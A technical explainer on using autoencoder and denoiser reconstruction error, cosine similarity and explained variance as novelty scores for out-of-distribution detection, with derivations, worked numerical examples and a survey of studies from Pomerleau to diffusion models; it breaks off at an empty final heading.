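# Reconstruction error and cosine similarity as novelty scores: detecting unfamiliar inputs with autoencoders and denoisers

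## What is a reconstruction-based novelty score, and what does it assume?

Novelty detection is the task of telling whether a new input resembles a machine-learning model's training data. Reconstruction-based methods train a model to reproduce its training data under a constraint that prevents plain copying, such as a very short internal summary or a layer of added noise. The novelty score of a new input is a single number that measures how much the model's output differs from that input. A larger difference suggests that the input is less like the training data.

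An input from the same source as the training data is *in-distribution*, and one from a different source is *out-of-distribution* (OOD). "Novel" and "unfamiliar" are looser words for OOD, and many papers write "anomaly" or "outlier" instead. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) distinguish between anomalies, outliers and novelties. If cats are the normal data, a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed of cat is an outlier and a new breed is a novelty. The review then drops the distinction because the methods for detecting all three are essentially the same.

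### Why a deployed model needs one

A classifier trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of object will put any photograph into one of the ten, even if it shows something else. Its confidence doesn't reliably drop when this happens. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment in which merely rotating a handwritten digit led a network to classify it as a different digit with high confidence.

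*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) studies agents that choose actions in settings such as robotics, driving and industrial control, where a broken sensor or a change in the surroundings can degrade behaviour without any visible error. If a detector raises an alarm, the system can defer or switch to a safe controller. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews how such detectors can support the safety case for an autonomous system throughout its life.

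Novelty detectors are usually built by modelling the familiar data alone and treating departures from that model as suspect. Training a classifier to separate familiar from novel inputs would require labelled examples of both, but Ruff and colleagues point out that labelled anomalies often do not exist, and that where a few do exist they rarely cover every way of being abnormal. For example, a hospital can gather thousands of ordinary scans, but it cannot gather images of a fault its scanner will develop next year, and a classifier trained on last year's faults might miss the new one.

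This has its own drawbacks. If the familiar data drift, for example because the hospital buys a scanner from another manufacturer, harmless inputs start to look novel. Familiar data can also vary a lot. In biomedical data, the differences among healthy people are often as large as the difference between a healthy person and a patient.

### The basic procedure

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, describe about the simplest version of a reconstruction-based novelty score. They use the MNIST images, which are small grey pictures of handwritten digits, and in each experiment one digit is the familiar class. One of their networks, for example, is trained only on zeros. The network is an *autoencoder*. Its encoder turns the 784 pixel values of an image into a short list of numbers, the code, and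 its decoder turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both parts to make the output, called the *reconstruction*, as close to the input as possible on average.

The method might detect novelty because its code is short. If the code had as many entries as the image has pixels, the network could learn to copy any image unchanged, and it would reconstruct sevens as well as zeros. A code of eight numbers can't do that. The network lowers its training error most by using those numbers for the ways in which zeros differ from one another, such as width, slant and stroke thickness. They then carry little information about the corner of a seven, so the network should reconstruct a seven badly. Anything that limits the information reaching the output in this way is called a *bottleneck*. In a sparse autoencoder, the bottleneck is a limit on how many entries of a long code can be active at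 once.

To score a new image x, a detector computes its reconstruction x-hat and subtracts x-hat from x to get the *residual*. It then reduces the residual to a single number, usually its mean squared size, though some detectors compare the directions of x and x-hat instead. If the number exceeds a threshold chosen in advance, the detector flags the image as OOD.

In a *denoiser*, the bottleneck is the noise added to the input. During training, a program adds random noise to each clean example and the network learns to recover the clean version. The noise destroys part of the input, so the network has to fill the gap from regularities in the training data. The noise level, sigma, is the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, is a denoiser trained at many noise levels. To compute the usual score for such a model,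 as given in *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026), one adds noise to the new input, denoises it, and measures the squared distance to the original, then averages over many random draws and several noise levels.

Scientists routinely use this procedure. *Deep Neural Networks Hunting Ultra-Light Dark Matter* (2025) describes an autoencoder trained only on normal time series, which flags any series whose error exceeds a preset threshold as a possible signal. In *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra* (2026), astronomers trained ten autoencoders on a small set of spectra and then scored a larger set. The errors ranged from roughly 10^-4.5 to 10^-2.5, and the spectra worth a closer look were in the upper tail. In both studies the score only ranks the objects, so someone has to examine them to find out whether a signal is new physics or a star is strange.

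### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

Suppose four familiar inputs get novelty scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and three novel inputs get 0.4, 0.8 and 1.1. A detector that flags scores above 0.6 catches two of the three novel inputs, a *true positive rate* of 2/3. It also flags one of the four familiar inputs, a *false positive rate* of 1/4. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three novel inputs but also flags half of the familiar ones. No threshold separates the two groups perfectly, so the right choice depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do.

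To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers mostly report the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold is lowered. *SG-OIF* (2025), a paper on noisy image data, states that the area under it is the probability that a random positive example (here, a novel input) scores higher than a random negative one. We can find this probability by counting pairs of one novel and one familiar input, of which the example has 3 × 4 = 12. The novel input at 0.4 outscores two familiar ones, the one at 0.8 outscores three, and the one at 1.1 outscores all four. That makes 9 pairs out of 12, an AUROC of 0.75.

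AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for random ranking, and it falls below 0.5 when a detector does worse than guessing. *SG-OIF* gives the range as 0.5 to 1, which leaves out such detectors. If the three novel inputs had scored 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4, they would have scored higher than the familiar inputs in 3 of the 12 comparisons, and the AUROC would be 0.25. When novel inputs score lower on average than familiar ones, it is a case of *inversion*, which happens fairly often with reconstruction scores.

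AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare novel inputs are. If one input in ten thousand is novel, a false positive rate of 1% produces about a hundred false alarms for every novel input. For such settings, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends also looking at the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of alarms that are correct.

On MNIST, Denouden and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.999 from reconstruction error when the familiar digit was 1 and 0.778 when it was 8, using the same general network design. Both figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the code length that worked best for each digit.

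### The assumption

A reconstruction-based novelty score assumes that the model reconstructs familiar inputs better than unfamiliar ones. The model may still reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well, as long as it does better on familiar ones.

Training does not guarantee that novel inputs will reconstruct poorly. The objective rewards accurate reconstruction of familiar inputs, but training includes no novel inputs, so nothing penalises the model for reconstructing those accurately too. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* and call the assumption "not generally reliable". A bottleneck makes the assumption more plausible, but the right tightness is hard to know beforehand. A bottleneck that is too loose lets the model reconstruct novel inputs accurately, while one that is too tight loses legitimate variation among familiar inputs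 and raises their scores.

The assumption is an empirical claim that can hold for one combination of model, training data and kind of novelty and fail for another. Denouden and colleagues trained a network with a 16-number code on zeros, and they show other digits that it reconstructed better than at least 48% of the held-out zeros. Any threshold that catches those digits also flags nearly half of the held-out zeros. Javid and colleagues report the same problem with diffusion models, including cases where the novel images as a group are reconstructed better than the familiar ones.

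### Early versions of the idea

Reconstruction-based novelty scores are older than deep learning. In the early 1990s, *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* described a small network that steered a test vehicle using camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. Its author, Pomerleau, added a second set of outputs that rebuilt the image from the same hidden units, and trained the whole network on several hundred images from about three minutes of human driving. He measured the match between each image and its reconstruction by their correlation, because overall brightness and contrast can shift even on a familiar road. (Correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting each image's mean.) Over a quarter mile where the road changed from a single lane to a two-lane street, reconstruction error and steering error had a correlation of 0.92. The vehicle slowed down when the match was poor. The system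 could also choose among several networks, each trained on a different type of road, by picking the one that rebuilt the current view best.

That number is impressive, but it comes from one short stretch of road. Pomerleau wrote that the method worked because the network had few hidden units and was trained on a narrow range of situations. A large diffusion model trained on a broad mix of images meets neither condition.

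In *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995) described Hippo, a system that trained an autoencoder on positive examples only and classified a new example as positive if the network reconstructed it accurately. According to a follow-up paper, *Supervised Versus Unsupervised Binary-Learning by Feedforward Neural Networks*, this one-class network was more accurate than an ordinary supervised network on two of three real-world tasks and equally accurate on the third, even though the supervised network had trained on both classes.

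In *Outlier Detection Using Replicator Neural Networks* (2002), Hawkins, He and colleagues used reconstruction error to find outliers in large databases, and believed they were the first to do so. Unlike Hippo, their method did not require clean training data. They trained networks on unlabelled samples that already contained some of the outliers, reasoning that common patterns would dominate the training error and the networks would reconstruct rare ones poorly. In a public set of network-connection records, 2,211 of the 567,497 web connections were intrusions, and all of them were among the 1% of records with the highest error.

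That result is a little less striking because the intrusions were very easy to detect. They formed one tight cluster, far from everything else. Each web record had only three numerical features, and the network's middle layer had three units, so the bottleneck came entirely from restricting each unit to one of four levels, which allows 64 possible codes. Of the 2,211 intrusions, 2,202 fell into a single code, along with just 31 normal records.

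Sakurada and Yairi (2014) brought the method into its present form in *Anomaly Detection Using Autoencoders with Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, a standard citation for it. They compared autoencoders with principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses data by projecting them onto a flat subspace. An autoencoder with only linear layers learns that same subspace, so the comparison shows what nonlinearity adds. The autoencoders detected subtle anomalies that PCA missed, both in simulated data from a chaotic system and in spacecraft telemetry, and training them as denoisers improved accuracy further.

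A later paper, *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?* (Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl, 2018), compared autoencoders and several deep generative models with a nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance to the closest training examples, on 35 non-image datasets. When every method was tuned using all the test labels, which novelty detection usually lacks, the autoencoder's average rank among six methods was 3.47, against 3.94 for nearest neighbours (lower is better). When tuning used labels for only the most suspicious 1% of samples, which is closer to practice, nearest neighbours had an average rank of 2.14, against 3.13 for the autoencoder. Neither difference was statistically significant by the paper's test.

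### The more direct route: likelihood

Reconstruction error is an indirect test of whether an input is probable under the training data. Some generative models allow a more direct test because they compute a probability density for any input. One could train such a model and reject inputs with low density, a proposal that Nalisnick and colleagues trace to Bishop in 1994.

They tried it and found, unexpectedly, that a model can rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones. They trained Glow, a model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored held-out CIFAR-10 images and images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, in bits per dimension, where lower means more probable. The held-out CIFAR-10 images got 3.464 and the house numbers got 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300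 bits per image. Even the training images, at 3.386, were rated less probable than the house numbers. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise rated handwritten digits as more probable, and two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more probable.

One fix is to flag inputs whose density is either unusually high or unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests this on small batches of images. The method failed with a Glow model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, because the densities of CIFAR images were even closer to the expected value than those of held-out faces.

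Javid and colleagues present reconstruction error as the natural alternative to density for diffusion models. But a density must add up to one over all possible inputs, so a model that raises it in one region has to lower it somewhere else. Reconstruction error lacks this safeguard, so a network could in principle reconstruct every possible image accurately without doing any worse on the training data.

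## Why should a denoiser do worse on unfamiliar inputs?

Many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one, but a denoiser has to output a single image. Training makes it favor outputs that resemble its training images. That usually helps on a familiar input, but on an unfamiliar one it moves the output away from the true clean image.

### The best guess is an average

Let x be a clean input and y = x + n its noisy copy, where n is Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with variance σ² on each coordinate. Training adjusts the denoiser D to make the squared distance between D(y) and x small on average. Different clean inputs can produce the same y, and their average, weighted by each one's probability given y, is called the *posterior mean*. For any output, the average squared error over these inputs is the squared distance from the output to the posterior mean, plus the inputs' own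 average squared distance from that mean. Only the first part depends on the output, so the best output is the posterior mean. Milanfar and Delbracio (2025) reach the same result in *Denoising* by differentiating the error, and they attribute the blurry look of many denoised images to this averaging.

Suppose the training data are single numbers, half of them 0 and half 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. If the noisy value is 4, the clean value was either 0 (with noise of 4) or 10 (with noise of −6). Noise of 4 is about three times as likely as noise of −6, so the posterior probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, and the best output is about 2.5, which never occurs in the training data.

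When this denoiser receives a novel input, 20, the noisy copies land around 20. There, 10 is a far better explanation than 0, so the output is almost exactly 10 and the squared error is about 100. For the familiar input 10, the squared error averages between 3 and 4. The denoiser can only output averages of 0s and 10s, so it cannot reconstruct 20.

Milanfar and Delbracio derive that if the training examples were the only possible clean inputs, the best output would be a weighted average of them, with weights that shrink rapidly with an example's distance from y. A larger σ makes the weights more even, so more distant examples contribute to the average.

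### Tweedie's formula

There is another way to write the posterior mean, which makes the direction of the pull visible. Let p(x) be the probability density of the clean training data, and let p_σ(y) be the density of their noisy copies. To get p_σ, one blurs p with the noise:

p_σ(y) = ∫ p(x) g(y − x) dx

Here g is the Gaussian density of the noise. Its gradient with respect to y is g(y − x) times (x − y)/σ², so

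∇p_σ(y) = (1/σ²) ∫ (x − y) p(x) g(y − x) dx.

Now divide both sides by p_σ(y). On the right, p(x) g(y − x)/p_σ(y) is the probability density of x given y, by Bayes' rule. The integral therefore becomes the posterior mean minus y. On the left, a gradient divided by the function itself is the gradient of the logarithm. Rearranging gives

D(y) = y + σ² ∇log p_σ(y).

This is *Tweedie's formula*. Herbert Robbins reported it in 1956 and credited it to a personal communication from Maurice Tweedie. Koichi Miyasawa published it independently in 1961 (*A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising*, 2024), and some papers name it after him. The derivation above follows *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser* (Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2020).

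The ideal denoiser moves a noisy input in the direction in which the log density of noisy training data rises fastest, by a distance of σ² times the rate of increase in that direction. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli stress that the relevant density is the blurred one, p_σ, and that the ideal denoiser makes the whole correction in a single step at any noise level.

Far from the data, the density is nearly zero and its gradient is tiny, but the gradient of its logarithm is large. This is because the gradient of the logarithm measures proportional change, and the density still falls by a large proportion with each step outwards. In the example of 0s and 10s, the log density has a slope of −10/9 at y = 20. Multiplying this by σ² = 9 gives a correction of −10, the full distance back to the nearest familiar value.

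### The residual follows the slope, not the density

It is tempting to conclude that the size of the correction tells us how improbable an input is. Some researchers did read reconstruction error that way, as a stand-in for negative log density. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, showed that this is wrong. When the training noise is small, feeding a clean x directly to the ideal denoiser gives a residual whose size is approximately σ² times the size of the gradient of log p(x). So the error measures how steep the log density is at x, and its height does not enter. (The diffusion literature calls this gradient "the score", an unlucky name next to "novelty score".)

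Alain and Bengio also trained a denoising autoencoder on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane and drew an arrow at each location from the input to its reconstruction. Near the spiral the arrows pointed towards the closest arm, and on the spiral they shrank to almost nothing. They also shrank halfway between two arms, where there are no data, because the arrows on either side point to different arms and have to pass through zero in between. An input there can therefore get a low reconstruction error. The plots show the two best-looking results of several training runs, so they illustrate the theory's prediction but not how reliably a network learns it. The 2012 review *Representation Learning* concludes that we "cannot equate low reconstruction error with high estimated probability".

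The same gap appears with rare but familiar inputs. Suppose 99% of the training images are photographs and 1% are X-rays, and that no photograph looks like an X-ray. At moderate noise, a noisy X-ray can only have come from an X-ray, so the posterior mean averages over X-rays alone and the 1% cancels out. X-rays will get low errors if they are easy to denoise, however rare they are. This is often desirable, since X-rays were in the training data, but it means the error does not rank inputs by probability.

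### A worked example

The noise a detector adds to the test input is a second source of error. Some of it remains after denoising because the denoiser can't separate it from real variation in the data. A case simple enough to solve by hand shows both sources.

Let the training data be points in the plane, Gaussian with mean 0, with variance 4 on the first axis and 0.04 on the second. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.2, so the data form a long thin cloud. On an axis with variance v, the noisy data are also Gaussian, with variance v + σ². The slope of their log density at y is −y/(v + σ²), and Tweedie's formula gives

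D(y) = y − σ² y/(v + σ²) = [v/(v + σ²)] y.

The denoiser shrinks each coordinate towards the mean, and shrinks it more on axes where the data vary less. This rule is the Wiener filter, and *Optical Coherence Tomography Noise Reduction Using Anisotropic Local Bivariate Gaussian Mixture Prior* derives it for pairs of independent coefficients in tomography images.

To find the novelty score of a point x, put y = x + n into the formula and subtract x. On each axis the error is

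−[σ²/(v + σ²)] x + [v/(v + σ²)] n.

Square it and average over the noise. The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero, and the average of n² is σ². Adding up the axes gives the expected score:

Σ [σ²/(v + σ²)]² x² + σ² Σ [v/(v + σ²)]²

The first sum is the pull towards the data, and equals σ⁴ times the squared slope of log p_σ at x. The second is the remaining noise, which is the same for every input.

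With σ² = 0.01, the denoiser keeps 99.75% of the first coordinate and 80% of the second. The remaining noise adds 0.01 × (0.995 + 0.64), or about 0.016, to every score.

The point (2, 0) is one standard deviation out along the cloud, so it is quite typical. Its pull is (0.01/4.01)² × 4, or about 0.00002, and its score is about 0.016. This is close to the average score over the training data, about 0.018, so the point does not look unfamiliar.

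The point (0, 2) is just as far from the mean, but it lies ten standard deviations out across the cloud. Its pull is (0.01/0.05)² × 4 = 0.16, and its score is about 0.176, nearly eleven times that of (2, 0), so the detector picks out the novel point.

The point (20, 0) is also ten standard deviations out, this time along the cloud, and is exactly as improbable as (0, 2) under the training distribution. But the log density falls slowly in that direction. Its slope has a magnitude of about 5 at (20, 0), against 40 at (0, 2), and the score at (20, 0) is about 0.019. A detector based on density would treat the two points alike, while reconstruction error would almost certainly miss (20, 0).

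The contrast between the axes depends on the noise level σ. A novel input is detectable along an axis only if σ is not too small compared with the spread of the data along that axis, so the same points would get different scores at other noise levels.

### What the detector compares, and in how many steps

The score compares the output with the clean input x, which the detector has because it added the noise itself. It could instead compare the output with the noisy input y. By Tweedie's formula, that difference is σ² times the slope, so it at first looks like the better measure. It separates the two inputs in the two-axis example very well, with an average squared difference of about 0.0004 for (2, 0) and 0.16 for (0, 2).

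Comparing the output with y works badly when the data vary in only a small fraction of the available directions. If we add 1,000 axes on which the training data and both test points are always 0, the ideal denoiser sets these coordinates to 0 and removes all their noise. The comparison with x does not change, but the comparison with y now counts the removed noise as a difference. This adds about 10 to both scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 across noise draws. The real difference between the points, 0.16, is too small to detect against this variation unless the detector averages over many draws. Photographs resemble this second case, since Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli argue that they lie on or near low-dimensional surfaces in the space of all pixel values.

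Many diffusion models estimate the noise rather than the clean image. Comparing this estimate with the noise the detector added is the same as comparing D(y) with x, up to a factor of σ.

The explanation so far assumes that the denoiser runs once. A diffusion model generates an image by running it many times, removing a little noise at each step, and a detector can apply the same *reverse process* to a noisy test input. In the example of 0s and 10s with a noisy value of 4, one denoising step gives 2.5, while an ideal reverse process with random steps ends at 0 in about three runs out of four and at 10 in the rest. On images, a single step gives a blurry average of the possible originals, and the reverse process gives one sharp possibility.

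Sharp reconstructions are a disadvantage in a novelty score. On familiar inputs, a reconstruction sampled from the posterior has on average twice the squared error of the posterior mean, because the sample misses the mean by as much as the true input does. Le Bellier and Audebert (2024) also point out in *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* that each random run gives a different reconstruction, which adds estimation error to the score.

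A proposed deterministic alternative follows a differential equation from the clean image to a noisy one and back. Because each image has exactly one path, an exact solution run forwards and then backwards returns *any* starting image, familiar or not. The error this method measures must therefore come from the numerical approximation, and the posterior-mean argument does not explain why that error should be larger for novel images.

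### From the ideal denoiser to a trained one

A trained network only approximates the ideal denoiser described so far, and training penalises its errors only where noisy training inputs fall. Pascal Vincent proved in 2011, in work that Alain and Bengio summarise, that training a denoiser on Gaussian noise is equivalent to fitting the slope of log p_σ by least squares, averaged over noisy copies of the training data. Locations that those copies practically never reach have almost no weight in the average, so the network could be badly wrong there with almost no effect on its training loss.

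Noisy copies of novel inputs often land in such places. In the two-axis example, a noisy training point would have to be almost nine standard deviations out to land as far from the first axis as (0, 2), which would happen on average less than once in a billion billion training examples. The score of 0.176 therefore depends on the network learning to keep 80% of the second coordinate near the data and applying the same rule far away. If it copied its input unchanged there, its error would be just the added noise, and (0, 2) would score 0.02, barely above the familiar average of 0.018. The training loss would be practically the same in both cases.

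Alain and Bengio saw this kind of failure in their spiral experiment. When they trained with very little noise, the reconstructions were good near the spiral, but further out the network's corrections no longer pointed back to it. They warn that such a network can have false resting points far from the data, where the corrections shrink to zero and an input comes back unchanged. A novelty detector would give an input there a very low score. Training with enough examples at larger noise levels typically removed the problem, because some of the noisy copies then reached the outer regions. With too much noise, however, the network learns a blurred version of the density. Alain and Bengio also note that the corrections need not be the slope of any density, because an ordinary architecture doesn't force them to be.

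A network that matched the ideal denoiser for its own training set would be no use as a novelty detector either. At low noise, the best denoiser for a finite set of examples returns approximately the nearest example. Given a held-out photograph of a cat, it would return a different cat from the training set, so the error would be large even though cats are familiar. A useful detector needs a network that generalises from its examples to the distribution they came from.

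That ability to generalise can extend to novel inputs. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli describe a class of denoising networks that approximately project each image onto a small set of directions adapted to that image. If a novel image has clean edges and smooth surfaces, such a network may find suitable directions for it too and preserve most of the picture. Javid and colleagues give this adaptation to the input's geometry as a reason why diffusion models trained only on familiar images can reconstruct unfamiliar ones just as well.

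## What do squared error, cosine similarity and explained variance each measure?

A detector can compare an input x with its reconstruction x̂ (x-hat) by squared error, cosine similarity or explained variance. These measures can rank the same inputs quite differently, so changing the measure can make a detector miss a novel input it would otherwise catch, even with the same model.

The *squared error* adds up the squared differences over all coordinates:

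|x − x̂|² = Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here |v| is the length of a vector v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Most papers divide the squared error by the number of coordinates and report the mean squared error (MSE). This doesn't change how the inputs rank if they all have the same number of coordinates.

*Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

c = (x · x̂) / (|x| |x̂|)

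The dot product x · x̂ multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. The cosine c is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. A novelty score should rise with novelty, so detectors use the *cosine distance*, 1 − c.

### Length and direction

Multiplying out the squared error gives |x|² + |x̂|² − 2 x · x̂. By the definition of cosine, x · x̂ equals |x||x̂|c. Adding and subtracting 2|x||x̂| then gives

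|x − x̂|² = (|x| − |x̂|)² + 2|x||x̂|(1 − c).

Squared error is the sum of (|x| − |x̂|)², which depends only on the lengths of the input and output, and the cosine distance multiplied by 2|x||x̂|. So squared error rises if the output has the wrong length or the wrong direction, while cosine distance depends only on direction.

Suppose the input is x = (3, 4), which has length 5. If the model returns (1.5, 2), the output has the right direction but half the length, so the cosine similarity is 1 and the squared error is 2.5² = 6.25. If the model returns (4, 3), the length is right but the direction is off. The cosine similarity is then 0.96, and the squared error is 2 × 5² × (1 − 0.96) = 2. The shrunken output is therefore about three times worse than the turned one by squared error, but better by cosine similarity.

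Multiplying the turned example by ten gives an input of (30, 40) and an output of (40, 30). The angle is the same, so the cosine is still 0.96, but the squared error is 200. An input can get a high squared error simply because its numbers are large.

The thin cloud of points from the denoising example shows how much this can matter. The denoiser moved the novel point (0, 2) to about (0, 1.6), which gave it a squared error nearly eleven times that of the familiar point (2, 0). But (0, 1.6) lies in the same direction as (0, 2), so apart from the leftover noise the cosine is 1. With the noise included, roughly half of the familiar points would get a larger cosine distance than the novel one, because many familiar points lie close to the mean, so their vectors are short, and the same amount of noise rotates a short vector much more than a long one.

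If a detector rescales x and x̂ to length 1 before comparing them, the length term vanishes and the squared error becomes 2(1 − c), which is twice the cosine distance.

### Explained variance

*Explained variance* compares the model's errors with those of a trivial model. For a set of inputs with mean μ, it is

1 − Σ|x − x̂|² / Σ|x − μ|²,

where both sums run over the whole set. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the denominator as the error of a system that ignores its input and always returns the mean. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the model does no better than that constant answer. Nothing prevents the value from being negative, which means the model does worse.

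Explained variance is computed over a whole data set, and the inputs furthest from the mean count most. If 99 inputs lie at distance 1 from the mean and the model makes a squared error of 0.5 on each, the explained variance is 0.5. Adding one input at distance 10, with a squared error of 1, raises it to about 0.75, because that input supplies about half of the total variance.

A good overall explained variance can also hide very poor reconstruction of some inputs. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, trained a sparse autoencoder on language-model activations. They report an explained variance of 0.77 overall and −184 on the longest quarter of the activations, where the outputs were 9.5 times as long as the inputs. These figures can't come from one formula applied to one set of activations. The longest quarter holds at least a quarter of the variance, so −184 there would put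 the overall figure at about −45 or lower. Presumably the two figures use different baselines, samples or ways of averaging, so the formula behind any reported explained variance is worth checking.

A detector scores inputs one at a time, so it needs a per-input version:

1 − |x − x̂|² / |x − μ|²

The denominator is now the input's own squared distance from the mean. If a detector instead divided by the average variance of the training data, the denominator would be the same for every input, and the detector would rank inputs exactly as squared error does.

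The per-input version has a simple relation to cosine. Subtract the mean from both x and x̂, and let r be the length of the output divided by the length of the input. Dividing the squared error by |x|² gives 1 + r² − 2rc, and so

per-input explained variance = 2rc − r² = c² − (r − c)².

Explained variance never exceeds the squared cosine, and the two are equal only when r = c. For a given direction, r = c gives the output length with the smallest squared error. The term (r − c)² is the penalty for any other length.

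Principal component analysis (PCA) always meets this condition. It projects the centred input orthogonally onto a subspace, so the input, output and residual form a right-angled triangle with the input as its longest side. The cosine of the angle between input and output is then |x̂|/|x|, which is r. Per-input explained variance therefore equals the squared cosine for PCA and any other orthogonal projection of centred data, and the two rank inputs identically. A nonlinear autoencoder need not produce such a projection, so its explained variance usually falls somewhat below the squared cosine.

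Per-input explained variance is unstable for inputs near the mean, because it divides the squared error by the squared distance from the mean. In the thin-cloud example, the point (0.1, 0) is close to the centre of the training data. Leftover noise gives it a squared error of about 0.016, but its squared distance from the mean is only 0.01, so its explained variance is about −0.6. The novel point (0, 2) gets 0.96, so a detector that flagged low values would flag the ordinary point first.

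*Weakly-supervised anomaly detection for multimodal data distributions* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines several measures to detect anomalies in numerical tables, using a few labelled anomalies. A small network computes the final score from the cosine similarity, the relative error |x − x̂|²/|x|² and several features of the code. The method standardises the data first, so the relative error is one minus the per-input explained variance. Neither the cosine nor the relative error changes if x and x̂ both become ten times larger, so the two alone carry no information about absolute size.

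### Which mean to subtract

Explained variance on a set of novel inputs depends heavily on whether the variance is measured around their own mean or the training mean. Suppose the novel inputs have a variance of 4 around their own mean, which lies at distance 6 from the training mean, and the model's squared error on them averages 2. Around their own mean, the explained variance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Around the training mean, the variance is 4 + 6² = 40, so the explained variance is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. If the model gets 0.9 on familiar data, the same reconstructions score much worse than familiar ones with the first mean and slightly better with the second.

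When inputs arrive one at a time, a detector can only compute explained variance relative to the training mean. This inflates explained variance for inputs far from the training data, because the training mean is a very poor guess for them and almost any reconstruction improves on it.

Cosine similarity can also be high for a model that has learned only what all inputs share. Suppose every input is the sum of a shared vector m, of length 10, and an individual part of length 1 that is perpendicular to m. A model that always outputs m gets a cosine of 10/√101, or about 0.995. A model that outputs m plus the exact opposite of the individual part still gets 99/101, or about 0.98. Subtracting m from the input and the output first would give this second model a cosine of −1.

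When the individual parts are small compared with the shared mean m, the cosine distance is approximately the squared error between those parts divided by 2|m|². A detector that doesn't subtract m then uses a score close to squared error, which also depends on length.

Raw pixel values are never negative, so even two unrelated photographs usually have a fairly high cosine similarity. Pomerleau's correlation score avoids this by subtracting each image's average brightness. A detector could instead subtract the average training image, but an unusually bright image would still differ from an ordinary one.

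Papers on sparse autoencoders often list explained variance and cosine similarity side by side, as Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) do in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. Explained variance removes the mean, but the cosine similarity between an activation and its reconstruction includes it unless the mean is subtracted first. A high cosine similarity next to a middling explained variance may therefore reflect only a large shared mean.

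### Which novel inputs each measure misses

This table takes the mean to be zero and adds a fourth case, a small input that the model reconstructs at right angles.

| Input | Output | Squared error | Cosine similarity | Per-input explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (1.5, 2) | 6.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 2 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| (30, 40) | (40, 30) | 200 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

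The small input has the lowest squared error of the four, but its reconstruction is by far the worst by both cosine similarity and explained variance. The half-length output is the best of the four by cosine similarity but second worst by explained variance.

A novel input can have an unusual direction, meaning a pattern that the model can't represent. All three measures should detect this if the input is reasonably far from the mean. Squared error tends to miss it when the input is close to the mean, because even predicting the mean would give a small error. For example, a sensor stuck near its average reading might get a very low squared error. Whole data sets can also get low errors because they are easy to reconstruct. Javid and colleagues found that denoisers trained on CIFAR images gave lower errors on photographs of house numbers than on CIFAR images.

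Other inputs have familiar proportions but an unusual size, such as a vibration with the usual pattern at ten times the usual strength. If the model's output grows in proportion to its input, the squared error is 100 times larger than for an ordinary vibration, but the cosine and the per-input explained variance are unchanged, so neither detects the problem. If the model instead returns the right pattern at ordinary strength, the squared error is very large and the explained variance drops to 0.19, but the cosine is 1 and still doesn't detect the problem.

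A small defect, such as a scratch on a metal part, is hard to detect with any of the three measures because it affects few coordinates. Suppose the squared error on an ordinary grey image of 256 by 256 pixels averages 0.001 per pixel, or about 66 in total. A scratch that covers 20 pixels, with an error of 0.25 on each, adds 5 to the total, or less than 8%. If the total varies by 10% from one ordinary image to the next, that increase is too small to stand out. The usual fix is to compute a separate error at each location and base the image's score on the largest errors.

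Squared error also gives every coordinate equal weight, even if some are much harder to reconstruct than others. Suppose the residuals on familiar inputs have a standard deviation of 1 on the first coordinate and 0.1 on the second. The residuals (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) both have a squared error of 1.01, but (1, 0.1) is typical, while (0.1, 1) is ten standard deviations from zero on the second coordinate. The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this by scaling the residual by its normal spread in each direction.

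*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (2025) describes the baseline for a competition in detecting faulty machines by their sound. The baseline has two scoring modes for the same autoencoder. One averages the squared error over a sound clip. The other computes a Mahalanobis distance for each of the two domains that the training recordings come from and uses the smaller, so a clip only has to be normal for one domain to get a low score.

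### Comparing features instead of pixels

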